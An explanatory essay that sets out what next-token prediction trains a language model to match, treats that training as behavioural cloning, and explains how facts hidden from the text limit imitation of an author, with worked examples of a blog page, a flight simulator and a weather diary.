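# Predicting the process that generates a text versus imitating its author

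## What a language model is trained to predict, and what produced the text

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the passage and running the program again generates text. Chatbots and coding agents start out as language models. Their developers first train them on an enormous collection of existing text, adjusting the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next. This is usually called next-token prediction.

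A trained language model is partly an imitation of people, because people wrote most of its training text. But that text also contains program output, tables, page numbers and other material that no writer worded, and the training procedure treats it all the same way. How well "imitation of the author" describes the model depends on what the training objective measures and where the text came from.

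### Tokens, documents and corpora

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens beforehand. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, explains one widely used method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabularies hold roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Common English words stay whole, rare words are split into pieces, and long numbers tend to be split into chunks of three digits.

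*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) defines a document as a sequence of tokens and a corpus as a collection of documents. This definition matches practice better than the one in the lecture notes *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026), which define a document as a collection of sentences. That narrower definition fits a novel but excludes a server log. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes several corpora, including the Pile and Dolma. The Pile is 825 gigabytes of English text that includes academic articles, patents, web pages, books, film subtitles and chat data. Dolma has three trillion tokens and includes web text, academic papers, computer code, books and social media. Developers also filter what they collect by deleting duplicates, removing frequent boilerplate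 and scoring documents for quality. The document distribution, which is the probability with which each possible document occurs in the source of the training text, therefore depends on those filters as well as on what people and machines wrote.

### One page and its sources

Here is an invented document of an ordinary sort, the middle page of a blog post about a server fault.

> By the time I woke up, the site had been down for an hour. Ruth, who was on call, had already written to me:
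>
> "Disk on the web server is full. I moved the old logs off but something is still writing very fast. Can you look?"
>
> I logged in and counted the lines in the access log.
>
> `wc -l access.log`
>
> `48213 access.log`
>
> A normal night is about seven thousand. Most of the rest were errors:
>
> | Error code | Count |
> |---|---|
> | 500 | 31377 |
> | 502 | 8904 |
> | 404 | 212 |
>
> The cause was a retry loop that I had added on Monday and forgotten about.
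>
> Page 2 of 3

A reader takes this as one person's account, and in a sense it is. Span by span, though, the characters have different origins.

| Span | What produced it |
|---|---|
| The narrative sentences | The blogger, choosing words |
| The quoted e-mail | Ruth, writing to the blogger before the post existed |
| `wc -l access.log` | The blogger, typing an instruction to a computer |
| `48213 access.log` | The program `wc`, which counted the lines in a file that the server had filled |
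| The rows of error counts | A script that tallied the log, under headings that the blogger chose |
| `Page 2 of 3` | The blog's software, which splits long posts into pages |

The author is the person who composed the main text, here the blogger. The generating process is everything that causally produced the document: the blogger, Ruth, `wc`, the server, the tallying script and the blog software. The two overlap, because the blogger decided to quote Ruth and paste in the line count, and could have trimmed the quote or left out the count. But the blogger did not choose the digits 48213, and could not have changed them without making the post false.

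### The chain rule

Write a document as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The chain rule of probability turns the probability of the whole sequence into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The chain rule is an identity, so it holds for any distribution over sequences, however the text was produced. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a corpus of restaurant queries to calculate the probability of the sentence "I want English food" as 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. Their calculation conditions each word on only the previous one, an approximation that the chain rule does not require. The last factor, 0.68, is the probability of an end marker after "food". A model needs an end marker because without one the probabilities of all sequences of each given length would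 sum to one separately, and there would be no single distribution over texts of every length.

The number in the blog post, 48213, is an example of the rule applied to tokens. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into chunks of three digits turns it into "482" followed by "13". Suppose a model assigns equal probability to every five-digit number and none to anything else. It gives "482" a probability of 1/900, since the first three digits can be anything from 100 to 999, and then gives "13" a probability of 1/100. The product is 1/90,000, which is the correct probability for one of 90,000 equally likely numbers.

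The rule also works in reverse. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) points out that any complete set of next-token probabilities defines a distribution over whole sequences, and that every distribution that gives each sequence a positive probability corresponds to exactly one such set. So a program that only predicts the next token is also a model of entire documents.

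### Log loss and its minimum

Training usually scores each prediction by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The loss is one bit for a token given probability 1/2, about 6.6 bits for one given probability 1/100, and zero for one predicted with certainty. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.) Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the losses on a document's tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole document. For the uninformed model above, the digits of 48213 have a total loss of about 16.5 bits. The loss on the file name after them is close to zero if the model has learned that `wc` repeats the name it was given.

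This training needs no human labels. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that the text supplies both the inputs and the targets, since each token is the correct answer for the prediction made at the position before it. At every position the model receives the true preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong.

Now average over documents. Let $P$ be the true document distribution and $Q$ the model's. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives the key fact in three lines, by multiplying and dividing by $P(x)$ inside the logarithm:

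$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

Each expectation is over documents drawn from $P$. The left side is the expected loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, written $H(P)$, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, written $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is the average number of extra bits caused by the model's wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by reducing the divergence.

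A horse race illustrates the two terms. Jurafsky and Martin borrow a textbook example in which bets fall on eight horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and 1/64 for each of the other four. The entropy of that distribution is 2 bits. A model that treats all eight horses as equally likely has a loss of 3 bits on every bet, since 1/8 is 2⁻³. Two of those bits are the distribution's entropy and the third comes from the model's error, so a better model can reduce the average loss by at most one bit.

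In 1951 Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, telling them the right letter after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right at the first attempt, and the misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could branch in more ways. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated the entropy of literary English at around one bit per letter, given up to a hundred letters of context. He warned that the figure depends on the type of text. In a corpus that contains pages like the blog post, part of the entropy is uncertainty about how many lines a server wrote to a file, which differs from uncertainty about where a writer's thoughts will go.

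### What the ideal predictor is

Since the entropy is fixed, the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves the same split for single tokens, averaged over the contexts that precede them. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the unique minimiser as the true conditional distribution of the corpus, for every context that can occur in it. In other words, the ideal prediction after a given text matches how often each token comes next among all the documents in the distribution that begin with exactly that text.

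The result does not cover contexts that have probability zero under the corpus, so a model can reach the minimum and still behave arbitrarily on text that never occurs there. Training pushes a model towards the minimum, but no real model reaches it. Saunshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imperfect optimisation, finite data and the limited range of functions that a given network can express. They also show that a standard design, which scores each word against a short list of numbers summarising the context, may be unable to match the true distribution fully even with perfect training.

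$P$ can be the distribution of anything that comes in sequences. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states the identity for an arbitrary data distribution over token sequences of a fixed length, and other researchers have used it for data that no one wrote. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies it to models of jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Mohri and colleagues mention predictors whose tokens are price moves in a market or the demand for goods in a warehouse. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, where the source is a list of rewriting rules, each with a probability. They proved that the divergence is then a sum of terms, one for each top-level component of the grammar.

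The loss on the blog page is also a sum, with terms for the blogger's sentences, Ruth's e-mail, the digits that `wc` printed and the footer. Reducing the loss by one bit counts the same in any of them. The formula has no variable for the source of a token, and the training text doesn't label the source except where the words themselves reveal it. A good predictor still has to detect changes of source, because they change what is likely to come next. Right after `wc -l access.log`, a line count is far more probable than another confession about Monday, but two lines later the confession is far more probable. The model can infer these changes only from the preceding tokens, and it learns to do so only as far as that lowers the loss.

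### Predicting and acting

The remaining terms come from the study of agents. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives something back. An action is what the agent chooses to do, and an observation is what it receives back. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, given its past observations and actions. For the blogger, `wc -l access.log` is an action and `48213 access.log` is an observation. Learning a policy by predicting a demonstrator's recorded actions is called behavioural cloning, and next-token prediction closely resembles it as long as the demonstrator chose every token.

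The best action can also differ from the predicted one. Mohri and colleagues study a decision maker who plays a repeated game, such as rock-paper-scissors, using a next-token predictor whose tokens are the opponent's moves. If the model predicts rock, the player's best move is paper, so even a perfect predictor of the opponent would not imitate the player.

A model that has had only the training described so far is called a base model. Developers rarely release a base model to the public as a chatbot. They first turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, which is further training on demonstrations or rewards. Both kinds of model generate text by sampling a token according to their probabilities, appending it to the context, and repeating until they sample an end marker. The resulting text is called a rollout. During training, every token in the context came from a real document,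 whereas in a rollout a growing share of the tokens came from the model itself. When a base model continues the blog post, it generates the blogger's next sentence, the next command, and a line count for a file that does not exist all in the same way, by sampling from its probabilities.

Suppose a model predicts every part of that page, including the digits and the footer, about as well as anything could. Whom or what has it imitated?

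## Next-token prediction as behavioural cloning

Long before large language models existed, engineers used behavioural cloning, which trains a program to predict people's actions and then lets the program act. Next-token prediction fits the mathematics of this method exactly. But in the mathematics, the demonstrator, whose actions the program learns to predict, need not be a person, so the fit does not imply that a language model is a copy of whoever wrote its training text.

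### Cloned pilots

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists Pomerleau's 1988 work on autonomous driving among the classical applications of learning from demonstrations. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 1995) describes a 1992 project in which Sammut and three colleagues modified a flight simulator to record what its pilots did. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, flying out, turning back and landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action with readings such as airspeed, altitude and heading, producing about 90,000 logged events in total.

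A learning program then built decision trees that predicted each control setting from the readings. One tree for take-off amounted to holding the nose level if it was high enough and, otherwise, pulling up hard if the aircraft was moving. The researchers put the trees back into the simulator as an autopilot, which flew very smoothly because the learning program had pruned away many of the pilots' slips and corrections. But the trees contained no representation of a goal, and Bain and Sammut report that such a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside its training data.

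### The mapping to text

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats next-token training as equivalent to behavioural cloning, for which it cites Bain and Sammut.

| Part of the method | Flight simulator | Language model training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Instrument readings | The text so far |
| Action | Moving the stick, thrust or flaps | The next token |
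| Source of the next state | The simulator's equations of motion | Appending the token to the text |
| Demonstrations | 30 flights by one pilot | The corpus |
| Demonstrator | That pilot | Whatever produced the corpus |

Foster and colleagues give the general version. A task lasts $H$ steps, a number they call the horizon. At step $h$ the demonstrator sees a state $x_h$ and draws an action $a_h$ from a policy $\pi^\star$, the "expert policy". The environment then produces the next state. Each run also earns a reward, which is a score that the learner never sees. From $n$ recorded runs, the learner picks the policy $\pi$, out of a set of candidates $\Pi$, that minimises

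$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)}$$

If the states are prefixes and the actions are tokens, this is the log loss of next-token prediction, summed over a corpus of $n$ documents. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) details this special case, in which the environment only appends each token to the prefix. The measure of success is regret, the demonstrator's expected reward minus the learner's when each acts alone.

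Foster and colleagues stress that $\pi^\star$ is an arbitrary policy, so the "expert" need not be a skilled person. Next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over sequences, so a policy in this framework can too. For the access log from the blogger's server, the state is the log so far, the action is the next token, and the expert policy is the frequency with which such logs continue in each possible way. The mapping is as exact for that log, and for the particle jets that physicists have modelled with the same loss, as it is for a novel.

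Since the learner does not know the reward, Rohatgi and colleagues ask how large its regret could be under the least favourable reward with a total between 0 and 1. For text, this worst-case regret is the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over sequences, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of sequences. Imitating the expert, in this sense, means matching its distribution. Treating next-token prediction as behavioural cloning still lets us use several decades of theorems about cloning, including those about its best-known weakness.

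### How errors compound

A clone learns from the states that its demonstrator reached. Once the clone acts for itself, its mistakes can take it to states that the demonstrator never reached, where its training gives it little guidance. For example, a cloned driver that drifts towards the edge of the road was trained on few demonstrations of driving from there.

The older analysis puts a number on this. Suppose the learner departs from the demonstrator with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, each step is worth at most one point, and a first mistake can forfeit every point from then on. A first mistake at step $h$ costs at most $H - h + 1$ points, so the expected loss is at most

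$$\varepsilon \left( H + (H-1) + \dots + 1 \right) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With one error per thousand steps, the bound is about 5 points out of 100 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 out of 200 for a task twice as long, because it grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that the bound can be tight even in environments with only three states. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training agents that use websites, cites the bound as the classic argument for collecting corrections on the states that the learner reaches.

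Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a blunter argument about language models. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) of 100-token answers are free of errors. This falls to 13% at 200 tokens and below 1% at 500. On his slide, LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this judgement in September 2025.

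### What the formula assumes

The algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions, which are that the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in an interview that independence is a strong assumption.

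Repair makes the largest difference. Miranda models a text as either on track or off track, with some chance of returning once it is off. Suppose a text goes off track with probability 1% per token and recovers with probability 10%. In the long run it is on track at about 91% of positions ($0.10/0.11$), however long it gets. The chance that it has *never* gone off track still falls with length, as LeCun calculated. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) separates these two quantities, since a later claim can correct an earlier one without changing the fact that an error occurred. When the reader sees only the final form of a proof or program, the chance that it never went off track hardly matters.

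In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) again derives exponential decay, but explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an error. In the same analysis, the decay is slower if a perfect checker inspects and repairs the text at intervals. Such checking suits computer code better than poetry, because most mistakes in code violate some local rule, while a word in a poem may be wrong because of a line not yet written.

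The assumptions that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate also fail, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned an integer to each of several common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns, and the models did worse at turn 100 when that share was higher.

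This is worse than LeCun's formula implies, but it is roughly what a predictor of documents ought to do. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on likely continuations, and a page of sums full of mistakes probably does continue with more mistakes. A person asked to keep a running total has a different task, which is to get the total right. The effect disappeared in models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. One of these, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, so length alone did not make models that generate one token at a time fail.

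The formula also differs from imitation in that it concerns correct answers, which a perfect imitation of a document distribution need not produce. If all five-digit line counts are equally likely, an ideal predictor prints 48213 after `wc -l access.log` once in 90,000 attempts on average. Nearly every sample gives the wrong number of lines for the file, although all of them are valid samples from the distribution of such documents.

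Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, object that the learning itself can fail. LeCun's objection, by contrast, applies even to a model that has learned to predict the next token well but fails while generating, which a program that checks and backtracks might fix. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, the model sees the edges of a graph in which several paths lead out from one node, and must write the path from that node to a given goal. During training it always sees the true path so far, so it can find each later node by looking up the one edge that continues from the previous node. Only the first move requires looking ahead, and the models they trained did not learn it. The easy solution is to trace the path backwards from the goal, but the written path doesn't show this. A model can thus fit most of a demonstrator's actions without learning the plan behind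 them.

### Log loss and the length of a text

The quadratic bound came from counting wrong actions step by step. Foster and colleagues showed that log loss allows a better analysis. The log losses of single steps add up to the log loss of the whole run, so minimising them fits the distribution of whole runs. The researchers then considered the probability that the learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. Until they first disagree, the two have taken the same actions and passed through the same states. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the learner's move into unfamiliar states adds no extra factor of $H$.

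For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{8R \, \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length $H$ does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.4% of the maximum reward, whether a run has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

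There are three substantial conditions. First, the total reward must stay within $R$ however long the run is, which suits a single score for a finished text better than a score for each token. Second, the set of candidate policies must not grow with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues consider this reasonable for transformers, the usual network design for language models, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Third, the candidates must include the expert policy.

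The same beginning of a text can continue in many ways. When the demonstrator's choices are random in this way, the error bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times the data. If each step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations required can grow with the square of the text's length.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks as the experts. Regret stayed roughly level as they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game. But it increased with length in the test closest to language, where the expert had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, which requires a larger set of candidate policies.

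These results depend on actions being discrete, as tokens are. Compounding error is a worse problem in continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a force. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing only the learning procedure cannot prevent errors from compounding exponentially in that setting. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case in which the error grows as $2^H$.

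### When no candidate fits the corpus

A given network can express only some functions, so the condition that the candidates include the expert policy almost certainly fails for real language models. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when it fails, measuring the gap between two distributions by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions are equal. In some cases the best candidate is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the corpus, while the candidate that log loss selects is at a distance of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of tokens in a document. For $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and documents of 1,000 tokens, these distances are 0.0001 and something like 0.1.

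Minimizing log loss can select the worse model. Suppose one candidate is nearly perfect but assigns probability zero to one document in a million, such as a strange log file. Its expected log loss is infinite, so training selects a rival that is mediocre on everything.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that sums a loss over tokens can avoid a factor of order $H$. A method that compares whole sequences can avoid it, but takes too much computation to be practical. In the example used for the proof, though, the best candidate is only $2^{-H}$ away from the corpus, so the error that the theorem guarantees is also tiny. In practice, errors that grow with length are a sign of a poor fit between model and corpus, and generating one token at a time does not produce them by itself.

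### Indistinguishable over a window

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result that does not require the candidates to include the expert. They consider a test that receives the beginning of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. The test outputs 0 or 1, and its advantage is the difference in how often it outputs 1 in the two cases, averaged over positions. They prove that minimising next-token loss yields a model against which no test up to a chosen size has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The size of the network grows polynomially with $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the documents.

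The proof uses a successful test to build a better model. If some test has advantage $\alpha$, then lowering the probability of the continuations it flags reduces the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. A slightly larger network can implement this correction. So if no slightly larger network can reduce the loss by that much, no test of the chosen size has advantage $\alpha$.

Cao and Vempala also give a simpler bound that holds for a test of any size. If the model's loss exceeds the entropy of the source by $\Delta$ nats per token, the test's advantage on a window of $k$ tokens is at most $\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$. When $\Delta$ is 0.001, the bound is 0.07 for a window of 10 tokens and 0.22 for 100.

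The main theorem is about recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward, whereas most current language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the minimum for each network size, and its bound on the network's running time grows faster than exponentially with $k$. Each window follows a *real* prefix, so the guarantee no longer holds once the model has written more than $k$ tokens of its own. Within those limits it is a strong result about imitation, but the model still imitates the corpus. A window over the blogger's page might contain half a sentence, a command and a line count, and the model passes by producing all three in the right proportions.

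### Where the analogy breaks

In the flight simulator, the learning program had to predict only what the pilot did. The equations of motion supplied the aircraft's response, both in training and afterwards. For any recorded run, the logarithm of its probability splits into two sums, apart from a constant for the starting state:

$$\sum_{h} \log \pi(a_h \mid x_h) + \sum_{h} \log P(x_{h+1} \mid x_h, a_h)$$

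Only the first sum depends on the policy, so the learner can ignore the second, which describes the environment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, accordingly defines the cloning loss over demonstrated actions alone. *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* (Suc and Bratko, 2000) also has a program learn how the controlled system responds, but treats this as a separate learning problem.

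In text the second sum is zero, because appending a token to a prefix has only one possible outcome. The first sum therefore includes the world's responses as well as the expert's actions. The mapping counts `48213 access.log` as an action of the expert, just like the command before it, so a language model has to fit both. Developers can separate the two again when they train agents. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* notes that cloning for such agents typically applies the loss only to the action tokens. Ordinary training on documents does not distinguish action tokens from the rest.

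A corpus of web text also has no single demonstrator, since it mixes the styles of millions of writers. Bain and Sammut trained a separate autopilot for each of their three pilots because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. *Physical AI* warns that sets of robot demonstrations can mix the styles of several operators.

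Suppose half of the flights come from a pilot who uses the throttle for 90% of altitude corrections and half from one who uses it for 10%, and the learner can see all the earlier corrections in a flight. The best prediction for the first correction is 50% throttle. After one throttle correction, the flight is probably the first pilot's, and the prediction rises to 82%. After two, it is 89%. Neither pilot followed a policy of 50%, then 82%, then 89%. These predictions come from pooling both pilots' logs, and they approach one pilot's habits only as evidence about who is flying builds up. A language model that has just begun a document is in the same position as the learner before the first correction.

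The pooled policy also reproduces mistakes. The autopilots flew smoothly because their decision trees were pruned, but a predictor that minimises log loss has to give a spelling mistake the probability with which such mistakes occur.

Finally, the demonstrator's inputs are missing from the text. Bain and Sammut had already met a mild form of this problem. A pilot takes at least a second to react to a sudden event and often acts on where the aircraft is about to be, so the readings at the moment of an action are not the ones that prompted it. Bain and Sammut saw no way to identify the stimulus, so their simulator logged each action with the readings from some time earlier. Their data did include the readings, but the blogger's page does not include what was on the blogger's screen, the conversation on Monday, or the reason for writing the post. The formal expert has no access to these things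 because its state is only the text so far. Its probabilities are averages over all the situations that could have produced the same opening words, whereas the blogger was in only one of them.

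## What the author knew and the text leaves out

A diarist looks out of the window every morning and writes one word, "raining" or "dry". It rains on 30% of days, and each day's weather is independent of the day before. The weather is the hidden situation, meaning the facts that shaped an author's choices but do not appear in the text so far. The diarist's policy is deterministic given the view.

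A language model trained on the diary has only the earlier entries, which carry no information about today's weather. The best it can do is to give "raining" a probability of 0.3 every day. Its expected log loss is then

$$0.3 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.3} + 0.7 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.7} \approx 0.88 \text{ bits a day}$$

More training cannot reduce this. A predictor that could see out of the window would have a loss of zero.

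The diarist always records the weather correctly, and the model gives each word in the diary the right probability given the text alone. On a wet morning the diarist writes "raining", but the model, when sampled, writes "dry" seven times out of ten. Its entries match the weather on 58% of days (0.3² + 0.7²), which is no better than chance. Without a weather record, though, a reader could not tell which diary was the model's.

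### Four things a learner might recover

"Imitating the diarist" could mean recovering any of these:

| Target | What it is | In the diary |
|---|---|---|
| The document distribution | How often each word comes next among all documents that begin this way | "Raining" with probability 0.3, if the corpus is this diary alone |
| The author's choices given only the text so far | How often this author goes on with each word, across all the situations that could have led to the same opening | "Raining" with probability 0.3 |
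| The author's policy given the full hidden situation | What this author writes when the facts are such and such | "Raining" if it is raining, otherwise "dry" |
| The author's aims | What the author is trying to achieve | Perhaps an accurate record of the weather |

Next-token prediction trains a model to match the document distribution. For the diary, this is the same as the distribution of the author's choices given the text, because one person wrote every word. The two distributions differ for the blogger's page, which includes program output, and for any corpus that pools many writers.

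The probabilities of an author's choices given only the text describe how often the author makes each choice, not what the author would do if they *knew* only the text. A diarist who can see the weather might write "raining" on 30% of mornings. If the curtains were closed, the diarist would open them or leave the page blank rather than write "raining" at the same rate.

### The sum over hidden situations

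Write $s$ for a hidden situation. The probability of the next token is then

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{\le t}) \, P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, s)$$

The first factor in each term of the sum is the probability of a situation given the text so far. The second is the probability of what gets written next in that situation, which is given by the author's policy when the words are the author's own. For "raining" in the diary, the sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

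Training compares only the left-hand side with the text, so the model learns the sum and not its parts. Another diarist might never look outside, and instead roll a ten-sided die each morning and write "raining" on a one, two or three. The sum is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is again 0.3. The two diarists have different policies but produce diaries with the same distribution, so the same model is ideal for both. No one could tell from the diaries, however many there were, which policy produced them.

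Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general version for a learner that sees less than its teacher. If the learner can represent every policy that uses only what it sees, minimising the imitation loss gives it the teacher's policy averaged over all the situations that look the same to it. In one of their examples, a teacher knows which end of a corridor holds the goal and walks straight there. The learner starts in the middle and can see only the squares beside it. After perfect training, it steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. A competent walker who did not know where the goal was would instead try one end and then, if necessary, the other.

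*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a condition under which exact imitation is possible. Given what the learner sees, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher saw. If two situations look identical to the learner, both occur with nonzero probability, and the teacher acts differently in them, then the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

For text, we can measure how far this condition fails by splitting the entropy of the next token, $X$, given the text so far:

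$$H(X \mid \text{text}) = H(X \mid \text{text}, S) + I(X; S \mid \text{text})$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the situation. The second is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing the situation would save. A model's loss gives only the total, which is 0.88 bits for both diarists. All of it is mutual information for the diarist at the window, and all of it is remaining uncertainty for the diarist with the die.

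### Confident for the wrong reason

When the mutual information is zero, the text is a sufficient statistic for the circumstances, so knowing them would not change the prediction. In *The Need for an External Observer*, Corielli (2026) argues that next-token prediction is a useful guide only where the text is close to sufficient. The argument rests on a small model with two sources. One source strictly alternates between 0 and 1, and the other tosses a fair coin for each digit. The reader sees the digits but not which source produced them.

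In a simplified version of Corielli's example, a text comes from either a fair coin or a source that alternates between 0 and 1. Both are equally likely at the outset, and the source never changes. The text so far is 0 1 0 1 0. After the first digit, the alternating source always continues this way, while the coin does so once in 16 times. The probability of the alternating source is therefore 16/17, or about 94%, and an ideal predictor gives the next digit a 97% probability of being 1. If the digits came from the coin, the true probability is 50%, and the predictor's uncertainty is about 0.19 bits when it should be 1 bit. Corielli proves that this overconfidence occurs whenever the coin produces a text that the alternating source could also have produced.

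The predictor's 97% is still correct for the whole group of texts that begin this way, since 16 in 17 of them come from the alternating source. It is misleading only for someone who needs to know about this particular text, and nothing in the text shows that it is an exception.

Outside evidence helps if it is reliable enough. Corielli adds a signal, standing for a retrieved document or a tool's output, that identifies the true source with probability $\gamma$. When the signal points to the coin, the coin becomes the likelier source only if $\gamma$ exceeds the probability of alternation given the text alone. That probability is 94% in the example, so a signal that is right 90% of the time still leaves alternation at 64%. Only a perfect signal closes the gap entirely. For the signal to help, the model must also have learned how such signals bear on the text that follows.

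### When the context reveals the situation

Most writing contains more than a one-word diary, and a long enough context often reveals the situation. Suppose the diarist begins some entries with a remark about noisy gutters, on 80% of wet days and 2% of dry ones. After such a remark the probability of "raining" rises from 30% to 94%, and without one it falls to 8%. The average loss on the weather word drops from 0.88 bits to about 0.38. The formula is the same, but $P(s \mid \text{text})$ is more concentrated. Corielli regards programming as a favourable domain because earlier code, tests and error messages record much of the relevant situation.

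Whether a learner can identify a hidden fact depends on how long the fact lasts and whether it leaves traces. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which a hidden fact stays fixed for a whole run and influences what the learner later observes. A learner that uses the full history can eventually identify the fact, although cloning can still go wrong once the learner's own actions enter that history. They contrast this with earlier impossibility results, in which a hidden feature influences the expert and shows up nowhere else. A longer history does not help in those cases, or when the fact changes at every step and shows for only one step.

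The one-word diary depends on hidden facts of both sorts. The local climate lasts, so a model trained on many people's diaries could work out from a few months of entries whether this diarist lives somewhere wet. The weather on a given morning affects only one word.

The best-known evidence that models infer facts about authors concerns lasting facts, such as what an author believes. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, and a linear classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth token in 98% of new articles. Starting the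 network from the average activity for one type of author made it write that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to track the type of author behind each article, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent.

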